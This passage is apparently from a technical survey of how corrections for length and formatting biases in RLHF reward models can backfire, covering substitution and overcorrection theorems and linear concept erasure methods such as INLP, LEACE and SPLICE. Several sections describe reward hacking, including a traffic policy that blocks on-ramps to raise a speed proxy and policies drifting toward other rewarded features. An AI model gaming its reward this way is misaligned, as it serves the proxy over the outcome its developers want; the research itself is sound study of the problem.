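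The judge's preference for length complicates the comparison, since the corrected policies with longer responses also won more often. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that the responses GPT-4 preferred in one large set of comparisons averaged 325 words, while those it rejected averaged 239. Length can't fully explain the results, because the uncorrected policy produced the longest responses and still lost to the adaptive one. Bu and colleagues compared the policies at the same training step rather than at the same response length. This may explain why *ODIN* did worse here than in its developers' experiments, where its policies scored higher than uncorrected policies with responses of equal length.

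### Corrections and format preferences

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether a correction aimed at other biases changes a reward model's taste in formatting. For each kind of formatting, they took 200 responses that used it, removed it and left the rest of the text unchanged. A neutral reward model would prefer the formatted version half the time. They tested a reward model called FsfairX before and after another team had fine-tuned it on data designed to reduce several biases, none of them about format:

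| Preference for responses with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84% |
| Emojis | 15% | 28% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

The reward model's preference for bold type weakened, but its preference for lists grew, and its mild preference for an affirmative tone became a stronger dislike. With 200 pairs, changes of this size are unlikely to be sampling error. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the debiased reward model to see which of these changes would appear in the policy's responses.

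In another of their experiments, leaving one formatting bias out of the training data had little effect on the other. They trained reward models on a dataset without bold type or lists, plus a few pairs that rewarded one or both. With both kinds of pair, the reward model preferred bold type 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time. With only the bold pairs, it preferred bold 88% of the time, and with only the list pairs, it preferred lists 79.5% of the time. Refitting theory predicts this, because each added pair differed in only one kind of formatting, so neither kind could stand in for the other.

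Removing every example of a format didn't quite guarantee a neutral reward model. The one trained without any of the added pairs preferred lists 51% of the time and bold type 57.5% of the time. The preference for bold type may come from the language model it was built on, although with 200 pairs, a difference of 7.5 points from 50% is only just outside the range expected by chance.

### Corrections without visible harm

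Several length corrections have produced better policies. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) trained a reward model on answers rewritten either to change length while preserving meaning or to change content at about the same length. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the resulting policy wrote shorter responses, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 18.97% to 37.18%. This result comes from one family of small models and has no reported margin of error.

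In *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023), Shen and colleagues trained a small additional model to absorb the length bias and discarded it before reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the corrected policy to the uncorrected one in 57% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, and two automatic judges did so in about 60%. The corrected policy's responses were shorter in all six configurations. Zhao and colleagues' fitted-curve method raised the length-adjusted win rate in all seven settings they tested, with shorter responses.

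Such win rates can miss a change like the one in the GRPO experiment, where accuracy fell on one test and held steady on another. None of these studies measured the trained policy's confidence. The length adjustment is also imperfect, since one model's adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to write changed. That range is too small to explain the gain Kim and colleagues obtained, but it could explain smaller ones.

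A task with a checkable answer avoids this problem. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) added a length penalty when training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make yes-or-no judgements about stories. The largest penalty was half a point, for a response of the maximum length, and responses cut off at the limit earned nothing. Accuracy rose and responses became shorter. The paper suggests that a suitable penalty may be harder to find for long-form writing, where length is part of the task.

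## Why tests on a fixed dataset cannot separate success from substitution

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses. In the GRPO experiment, the researchers found the harm only because they went on to train a policy and measured its confidence and factual accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that better benchmarks of the usual kind would not remove this problem, because a correction that works and one that does harm can get identical scores on every test that uses only the audit distribution.

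### Outcome classes from two measurements

To define success for the proof, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, with the same β and reference policy. They record the change in average true reward and the off-target drift of every unwanted feature except the target. A feature counts as unwanted if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed.

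| | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| True reward stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The table does not include the target feature. If length is uncorrelated with everything else, a correction can shorten the policy's answers by a full standard deviation and still fall in the "no effect" cell. A developer who wants short answers for their own sake would have to include brevity in the true reward.

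The definition counts drift in either direction as a change, so subtracting the reliance on length in the worked example is neutral substitution even though formatting falls. The word "substitution" suggests that the policy has begun to exploit formatting in place of length, but both have decreased. A narrower definition would count only drift towards more of what the proxy rewards. It would exclude the worked example but probably still include the rise in confidence in the GRPO experiment, since reward models tend to favour confident answers.

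The outcome can also depend on the audit data, because the developer uses them to estimate the correction. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a proxy reward that contains both length and its square. If the audit responses have the same average length as the reference policy's, the regression gives length a coefficient of 1. Subtracting the length term lowers the true reward by 0.10 and the other unwanted feature by 0.15. If the audit responses are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the score falls with length over much of their range, and the coefficient is −1.4. Subtracting that term adds a reward for length, which raises the true reward by 0.14 and the other unwanted feature by 0.21. The same reward model and procedure therefore produce harmful substitution in one case and contaminated success in the other.

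### One set of test scores, four outcomes

The impossibility theorem holds the reward, the correction and the audit data fixed and varies only the reference policy. The proxy reward is F1 + F2 + F3 and the true reward is F3. On the audit distribution the three features are uncorrelated, so the reliance on length is 1 and the corrected reward is F2 + F3. Among the reference policy's responses, however, length may correlate with the other two features. By the drift formula, subtracting length changes the policy's average of any standardised feature by minus that feature's correlation with length, divided by β. Since the true reward is F3, the same formula gives both measurements. With β at 1, four reference policies give four outcomes:

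| Correlation of length and F2 | Correlation of length and quality | Change in F2 | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

If both correlations are zero, the correction has no effect. Ranking accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, the regression coefficients and every other statistic computed from the audit data are the same in all these cases, even for a tester who knows the true reward of each audit response. Adding test questions about sycophancy doesn't help, because it only adds more audit data. A correction that works with one language model may therefore fail with another.

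F2 falls in both rows where it changes, so neither row qualifies as substitution under the narrower definition. Both would qualify if length and F2 correlated at −0.5 instead of 0.5, because F2 would then rise by 0.5 in both rows. The changes in true reward would stay the same.

The harmful substitution in the third row also depends on comparing the policies at the same β. At the same KL divergence, the true reward would rise, because its correlation with the training reward goes up from 0.54 to 0.71. But a fixed dataset can't rule out harm at equal KL either. With correlations of 0.1 and 0.5, the correction lowers the true reward's correlation with the training reward from 0.73 to 0.71, while the reference policy in the first row still gives a gain.

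The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that they are common, and audit scores are informative in practice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO. Collecting more responses per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024), the reward model that scored highest of four on RewardBench produced the weakest policy, though the policies' averages differed by just 1.2 points and each policy came from a single run.

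The theorem also requires audit data that differ from the reference policy's responses. If the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can weight each response by exp(r/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, to estimate the averages of both optimal policies without training either. This works badly under strong optimisation, because a few responses get nearly all the weight. In the worked example, 1,000 sampled responses to a prompt give an effective sample size of about 58 when β is 1, and a million give about 11 when β is 0.5.

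### What would be enough

A companion theorem states that anyone with a list of the unwanted features, and the features and true rewards of responses from both trained policies, can tell the classes apart. Most of this follows from the definitions, because the classes are defined by changes in two kinds of average that can be computed from these data. It remains only to prove that the averages are finite and that no case falls into two classes. The result holds however the policies were produced, so it also covers corrections to direct preference optimisation.

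The theorem assumes that the true reward of both policies is known, but measuring it is the hard part. A developer who could do so would already know whether the correction had helped. The list of unwanted features helps explain the result. If the true reward fell and confidence rose, the developer might correct for confidence next. If the true reward fell but no feature on the list changed, a weaker length correction may be better.

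Measured changes are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues by default ignore any change smaller than its margin of error. A small study has wide margins, so it is more likely to find "no drift" and, if the gain in true reward is large enough to detect, to be classed as a clean success. Testing many features makes false findings of drift more likely. If none of ten independent features has changed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed at the 5% level. The researchers accept these false alarms to avoid missing a substitution. They also allow a threshold based on effect size, which would stop small studies from getting better results just because they are small.

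### Two length corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues tried two published corrections on responses selected by five reward models. The calibration by Huang and colleagues subtracts a fitted curve of score against length, and the probe by Fein and colleagues removes a length direction from the network's last internal vector. Fein and colleagues had already argued that corrections judged on statistics pooled over all prompts may not carry over to best-of-N selection, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

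The calibration passed the pooled test. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below compare the responses chosen with and without the correction, adjusted for length:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
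|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers within prompts, and three had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics problems, the error went the other way, with the same four models' correlations with length rising from between −0.024 and 0.030 to between 0.074 and 0.146. The share of the AllenAI model's chosen answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. With the probe, accuracy on these problems changed by no more than 0.2 points for the newer models and rose from 32.8% to 36.4% for DeBERTa.

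These results show that a pooled correlation is a poor test of a correction, but they are weaker evidence for the impossibility theorem. The correlation within prompts can be computed on fixed data without a trained policy, and it would have exposed the calibration's failure. But even this better statistic did not predict the win rates, which is stronger evidence for the theorem. The probe almost eliminated the AllenAI model's within-prompt correlation, yet that model had the worst win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model acquired the strongest preference for short answers, and its win rate went up.

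The gains and losses are small, with most win rates within two points of 50%, but all except the 50.1% are statistically significant. The researchers used the calibration at the strength that removes the pooled correlation and did not tune it for each reward model, a step Huang and colleagues leave to the user. The probe also comes from an overlapping research team. Nobody measured confidence, sycophancy or formatting in the selected responses, so the losses could come from overcorrection or substitution.

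### The survey of published methods

Lamparth and colleagues also checked 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning against their own definition of success. None reported the evidence it requires. Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting, two of them only in the best-of-N tests above. Another 12 measured an improvement in the trained policy but not the drift of a stated list of unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

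The survey is evidence only about what researchers report, so it doesn't show that 30 corrections failed or that any particular one moved a bias elsewhere. A method can also still be useful if its results fall in one setting. The probe improved the win rate for four of five reward models, and in the paper by Bu and colleagues, the uniform corrections lost to the uncorrected policy while the proposed adaptive method won.

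For the twelve works that reported improvement, the missing drift measurements may matter less than the count suggests. Substitution, by definition, excludes a rise in true reward, so if the improvement is real, the correction was either a success or a contaminated success, and many developers would be content with both. Lamparth and colleagues nevertheless consider harmful substitution compatible with these results, which is possible only if win rates and similar scores mismeasure the true reward, for instance because the judge favors confident answers as the reward model does. The doubt is reasonable, but settling it would require a better measure of the true reward rather than measurements of more features.

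### A guarantee based on correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ask when a higher proxy reward guarantees a higher true reward. They define a proxy as a reward whose correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation uses average speed as a proxy for commuting time. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. An optimised policy raises average speed by having self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely but the cars stuck behind them never arrive.

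Their bound limits how far this can go. For single-turn responses it reads

true gain / σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain / s − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where σ and s are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and both gains are measured from that policy. The χ² divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the new probability divided by the old one, minus 1.

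The bound follows from writing the standardised proxy as ρ times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. Training may increase either part. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error can't rise by more than √χ². If the average standardised proxy rises by more than √(1 − ρ²)·√χ², the excess must come from an increase in the true reward.

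In the worked example, the original reward correlates with quality at 0.59. At β = 4, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.11, and the actual gain is 0.25. At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, the bound is −2.6, so it guarantees no gain, although quality rises by 1. Subtracting the reliance on length raises the correlation to 0.89, and the bound at β = 1 then guarantees a gain of 0.46. A correction can therefore make stronger optimisation provably safe, and proving this does not require a list of unwanted features.

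This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the bound uses the correlation among the reference policy's own responses, together with the proxy gain and the divergence that training produces. The bound requires an estimate of the true reward for those responses. It also compares the trained policy with the reference policy, not with a policy trained on the uncorrected reward. In the harmful substitution case above, the true gain falls from 1.1 to 1.0. Both gains are positive, so neither policy counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

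The bound suggests penalising the square root of the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence, with a weight of s · √(1 − ρ²), so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The χ² divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If training makes a response 100 times more likely, its term in the χ² average is 99, while its term in the KL average is about 4.6.

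To test this in RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy scored 16.37 on the true reward, and a policy trained without any penalty scored 9.16. Either penalty prevented this collapse: the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty gave 16.94. The difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of the five KL runs, which was 0.27.

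### What to measure, and what the measurements miss

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against both the original and the corrected reward, through best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run. They recommend reporting the change in true reward, as scored by a judge independent of the reward model, and the drift in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also advise centring rewards and features within each prompt, reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction, and repeating the test with at least two reference policies from different model families and two sets of audit data from different kinds of annotator. Best-of-N takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it can predict the wrong direction of drift for training at a fixed β, as the calculations for best-of-16 showed.

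If the true reward falls and no other unwanted feature moves, they suggest trying the correction at partial strength. If some lower strength helps, the full correction was too large. If none helps, they infer that the target feature carried useful information. Their own example of overcorrection shows that this inference can be wrong. In that example, length has no weight in the true reward, yet every partial correction does harm because the reference policy's longer responses happen to be better.

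All of these measurements are averages. A correction could make half the answers far too terse and the other half far too long without changing the mean, and the classification would show no drift. The measurements also cover only the features on the list. A study that tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can find no change in any of them and still miss that the policy now fills its answers with headings.

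## Erasing a feature from a representation

A developer who doesn't trust tests of the score can try to remove length from the internal vectors that produce it. Linear erasure can guarantee that no linear predictor can recover length from those vectors on the data used to fit the erasure. If the model's last layer is linear, the score it computes from them is then uncorrelated with length on that data. Erasure usually also damages features correlated with length, such as formatting, and how much depends on the method.

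### Repeated null-space projection

An early method is iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier to predict the target feature, then projects every vector onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. That classifier can no longer predict the feature, but a new one often can from the remaining directions, so INLP repeats both steps with a new classifier each time.

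Suppose the representation in the worked example has three coordinates that hold F1, F2 and F3 exactly. The first least-squares predictor of length uses only F1, so projection leaves (0, F2, F3). Formatting (F2) still explains 36% of the variance in length, so the second predictor uses F2. The second projection leaves (0, 0, F3), removing the remaining information about length and all of formatting.

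Real networks have more dimensions, but erasing a feature can still remove many of them. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) compares methods for removing part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and classifiers could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method removed 17 dimensions.

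A single projection can be enough to erase a feature with two values if it removes the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) compared this projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

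### Whitening, projecting and undoing the whitening

Belrose and colleagues explain why one projection can be enough. They prove that no linear predictor of a categorical target beats the best constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the target. Equivalently, the representation has the same mean vector in every category. For a numerical target such as length, the zero-covariance result holds for squared error.

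In one direction, the proof replaces each vector with the mean of its category, which cannot increase a linear predictor's average loss when the loss is convex. If all the means are equal, the predictor then gives every example the same output, so it can't beat the best constant guess. In the other direction, a non-zero covariance gives the loss a non-zero gradient at the best constant guess, so a small gradient step would improve on it.

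Many linear maps bring the covariance to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Project out the direction of the covariance between the whitened vectors and the target.
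3. Undo the whitening.

With μ for the mean vector, Σ for the covariance matrix and P for the projection onto the direction found in step 2, the formula is

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

For a single numerical or two-valued target, LEACE is equivalent to regressing each coordinate on the best linear prediction of the target and keeping the residual. In the worked example, the best prediction of length is F1, so LEACE turns (F1, F2, F3) into (0, F2 − 0.6·F1, F3). Unlike the second round of INLP, it keeps the part of formatting that length doesn't predict.

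### The cost to a correlated feature

The loss for any second feature follows from the LEACE formula by a short calculation. Let a be the covariance of the whitened vectors u with the target, and b their covariance with the second feature. Because whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the best linear predictions are a · u and b · u. The variance that the second prediction explains is |b|², and the correlation between the two predictions is

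ρ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

LEACE removes the component of u along a. The best remaining predictor of the second feature uses the part of b at right angles to a, which explains |b|² · (1 − ρ²). Undoing the whitening doesn't change this, since a linear predictor can adjust its weights to compensate. The share of linearly explained variance lost is therefore

ρ² = squared correlation between the best linear predictions of the two features

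Erasing one feature removes 36% of the variance in the prediction of the second feature if the two predictions have a correlation of 0.6, 9% if the correlation is 0.3, and about 90% if it is 0.95. The second feature is unaffected only if the two predictions are uncorrelated.

The predictions can correlate differently from the features. Suppose that the number of words in prose and the number of words in lists are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that a representation records only their sum. The best prediction of either count then depends only on the sum, so the two predictions correlate perfectly, and erasing one count erases everything the representation encoded about the other. Erasing one of two correlated features can also leave the other intact, if the representation doesn't encode the part they share.

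### What happens to the score

The table compares LEACE with the other operations in the worked example. The last layer is frozen at its original weights (1, 0.5, 1). "Readable" means the share of a feature's variance that a new linear predictor could explain.

| Operation | Length readable | F2 readable | Score's coefficients (length, F2, quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1, 0.5, 1 |
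| INLP, one round | 36% | 100% | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0% | 0% | 0, 0, 1 |
| Mean difference projected out | 0% | 64% | 0.04, −0.07, 1 |
| LEACE | 0% | 64% | −0.3, 0.5, 1 |

LEACE gives the same score as subtracting the single-feature slope. If the developer then refits the last layer to the old labels by least squares, the result is again (−0.3, 0.5, 1), because no remaining coordinate, including formatting, predicts length or can replace it in the fit.

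The first round of INLP, like subtracting the reliance, leaves formatting unchanged, so length can still be partly read from formatting. Erasing all linear information about length here would damage the formatting feature, because formatting predicts length.

In the fourth row, the mean difference between long and short answers points along (1, 0.6, 0), because long answers also have more formatting. Projecting it out orthogonally leaves the same information as LEACE, but along a direction that the frozen last layer weights differently, and formatting's coefficient changes sign. Fein and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking the mean difference between concise and padded answers to the same questions. If padding added only length, this difference would point along the length axis, and the result would match the second row.

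### Why the best probe can point the wrong way

Training a linear probe to predict a feature also pushes its weights to cancel whatever interferes with the prediction. Suppose length and formatting are uncorrelated, and the network stores length along (1, 0) and formatting along (1, 1). The first coordinate is then length plus formatting, and the second is formatting alone. The best probe for length subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the direction in which the network stores length.

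Projecting out the probe's direction leaves only the combination F1 + 2·F2. Length is still 20% readable, and formatting drops to 80%, although the two features were uncorrelated. The mean difference between long and short answers is (1, 0) here. Removing that direction instead erases length completely and leaves formatting fully readable.

The model may use neither direction, since a later layer may respond to the first coordinate alone or ignore length altogether. Only a change in the model's output after an intervention shows that later layers depend on a feature, and this evidence can be misleading if the intervention also removes other features.

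### Probes trained on correlated data

Correlation is a second reason probes can go wrong. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied classifiers whose task is correlated with the concept the developer wants to remove. They prove that a probe for the concept can use task features even when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy.

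The proof is about max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if trained long enough. The probe will use the task features if they also separate the examples nearest to the boundary.

For example, suppose each person has a profession coordinate and a gender coordinate, and the sign of each gives the label. 90% of people are at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the rest are at (−1, 3) or (1, −3). The gender coordinate alone separates the genders with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of 1.41, so max-margin training produces that probe instead. Projecting onto its null space moves everyone at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the origin, which makes their professions indistinguishable. It would also move a new person at (1, 3) to (−1, 1), so a classifier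 that uses only the profession coordinate would now get that person's profession wrong because of their gender coordinate.

Kumar and colleagues tested this by applying INLP to classifiers that didn't use the concept. They trained the classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so a good removal method should have left their behaviour unchanged. In one test, the classifiers had to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

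Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested this on a synthetic dataset where the task and concept labels agreed for 80% of examples. When the classifier's accuracy started to drop, changing the concept in the text changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

They found related problems with adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a probe fails. It reduced reliance on negation words in the contradiction task, but substantial reliance remained, and it made no significant reduction on the Twitter datasets. Probe accuracy predicted these outcomes poorly. If the task and concept labels agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from a representation that contains only task features.

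LEACE doesn't train a probe, so it avoids the margin problem. It still removes the part of the task feature that correlates with the erased feature, because the edited representation must have zero covariance with the erased feature.

### Preserving a chosen feature

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to reduce this damage. Their method, SPLICE, brings the representation's covariance with the target to zero, as LEACE does, but also keeps its covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Among the maps that meet both conditions, it picks the one that changes the vectors least. A solution exists if, after whitening, no direction that covaries with the task lies entirely within the erased space.

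SPLICE and LEACE are the same map only if the covariances with the target and with the task are orthogonal after whitening; being orthogonal before whitening is not enough. This is also when the best linear predictions of the target and the task are uncorrelated and LEACE does not worsen prediction of the task.

In every other case the maps differ, but they lead to identical predictions if the developer retrains a linear last layer. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections with the same kernel, meaning that they send the same vectors to zero, assuming training without regularisation and a loss with a unique minimum. SPLICE therefore recovers none of the lost 36%. It makes up for the drop in covariance by amplifying what is left.

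The amplification matters if the last layer stays frozen or the retraining is regularised. In the variant of the worked example where length and quality correlate at 0.3, suppose the developer can label quality. With a frozen last layer and β at 1, LEACE lowers the optimised policy's average quality from 1.3 to 0.82, just as subtracting the single-feature slope did. SPLICE keeps it at 1.3 because the reward's covariance with quality hasn't changed. Both methods return average length to the reference level, but SPLICE takes the policy further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 1.00 compared with 0.45 for LEACE.

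Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE harmed performance on the main task less than earlier erasers did on Bias in Bios and Winobias, two tests of gender bias. These results are encouraging for frozen language models, but nobody has yet shown the same benefit for a reward model under optimisation, where the main obstacle would be the lack of labels for quality.

### Information that remains within groups

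After LEACE, the second coordinate in the worked example is F2 − 0.6·F1. Among answers with the same amount of formatting, this coordinate depends only on length, so anyone who knows how much formatting an answer has can calculate its exact length from a representation in which length is supposedly erased.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when the task and target labels are two-valued and associated, a representation can hide the target from linear predictors both overall and within each task group only by losing its linear information about the task. This result also applies to SPLICE, which requires zero overall covariance between the representation and the target.

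Their main test used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the target was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing:

| | Original | LEACE | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
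| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear task predictor much worse but left the tube detectable within each diagnosis. The small loss for the neural network suggests most of the task information remained in a form linear predictors couldn't use. In these tests, SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear predictors, as the theorem about kernels predicts.

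The conditional version, TC-LEACE, removes the covariance with the target within each task group and leaves the rest. It recovered most of the linear loss without making the tube noticeably easier to detect. The same idea would leave (0.6·F2, F2, F3) in the worked example if formatting were the task. Formatting would stay fully readable and length would be 36% readable. The frozen last layer would give the score 1.1·F2 + F3, which is the reward obtained earlier by refitting without length. Choosing between LEACE and TC-LEACE is therefore another form of the choice between removing a correlation and removing whatever length adds to the other features.

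He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. LEACE worsened linear predictors' performance mainly for strongly associated pairs. An approximate formula used measurements taken before erasure to predict the main part of this loss, with an average error of about 0.003 AUROC. The conditional version also had an advantage only for strongly associated pairs. Over all pairs, that advantage didn't remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

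### Non-linear traces

Two groups can have equal means and still differ in other ways. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every short answer, +1 for half of the long answers, and −1 for the other half. No linear predictor can use this coordinate to recover length, but its square separates the two groups perfectly.

In the celebrity photographs, a linear predictor trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear predictors reached 0.54–0.55 and small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can stop every non-linear predictor without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated.

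An earlier dispute about word embeddings, vectors that represent single words, showed that removing a gender direction can leave much of the gender information in place. One method set each neutral word's component along a gender direction to zero. Another trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could drop. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender association into two clusters by their corrected vectors. The clusters matched the original association for 92.5% of words with the first method and 85.6% with the second, compared with nearly 100% before correction.

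A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words and tested on 4,000 others reached 88.9% accuracy with the first method and 96.5% with the second, against about 98% with the original embeddings. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". With the first method, the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of its neighbours with the same bias fell only from 0.741 to 0.686.

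These results predate LEACE. The clustering suggests that the two groups of words still had different mean vectors, and LEACE would have removed that difference for the words used to fit it. The neighbours are harder to deal with because stereotyped words share many features besides gender, and an edit that removed all of those would also remove much of the information that makes the embeddings useful.

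### Other layers and further training

If a feature is erased at only one layer, a later layer may recompute it from other information. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, starting with the first. They fit each eraser to the activations produced by the already edited layers, because each edit changes the inputs to all later layers.

They used this to remove part-of-speech information from several language models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect, but an older eraser that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24. Both erasers remove the same linear information at each layer, so much of the older one's extra damage probably came from its changes to the rest of the representation. Someone using only the older method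 would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

The guarantee also applies only to the data on which the developer fitted the eraser. In the worked example, LEACE subtracts 0.6·F1 from formatting because the correlation is 0.6. If the correlation is 0.2 in a new set of answers, the subtraction is too large, and a linear predictor can explain 14% of the variance in length from the edited vectors. Sampling error has a similar effect even when the population hasn't changed.

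Further training can undo the erasure more directly. Suppose the eraser stays fixed while gradient descent updates the layers below it on the old labels. The refitted last layer leaves an error of 1.3·F1, so any update that writes length into a coordinate the eraser doesn't cover will lower the loss. If the third coordinate changes from F3 to F3 + 0.5·F1, length becomes 20% readable again. Refitting the eraser after each update would keep length from becoming linearly readable. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would then encode the feature non-linearly.

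### The Bias in Bios test

Researchers often test removal methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors and measured how much more often a classifier recognised a profession for one gender than for the other. Averaged over professions, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, probably because the gap is measured within each profession, where LEACE doesn't guarantee that gender is hidden.

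A harder version uses only nurses and professors, with training data in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man, or the reverse. The gender and profession labels are then identical up to sign, and so are their best linear predictions. The correlation ρ is 1, and LEACE would remove all linear information about profession. SPLICE has no solution. Any method that succeeds needs information beyond the labels.

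In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) split the activations of a small language model into many interpretable features and removed 55 that people judged relevant to gender but not to profession. On test data where gender and profession were uncorrelated, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 63% to 88.5%. Further training raised it to 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

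Other researchers later objected that the task is too easy to support a general claim. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear classifier on the same biased labels. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy using an early layer, without any edit to the model's features. In another test, they removed only the 10 features found directly after the word embeddings. Accuracy was 85.6%, which achieved most of the improvement from removing all 55. Most of the gender information in these biographies is in a few words, which a person can recognise and delete.

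The objection doesn't show that the method would fail elsewhere, and later studies of similar methods have used harder datasets. But success on Bias in Bios is weak evidence that one could separate sycophancy from correctness in a reward model, where no short list of words identifies either.

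## Fine-tuning with one direction blocked

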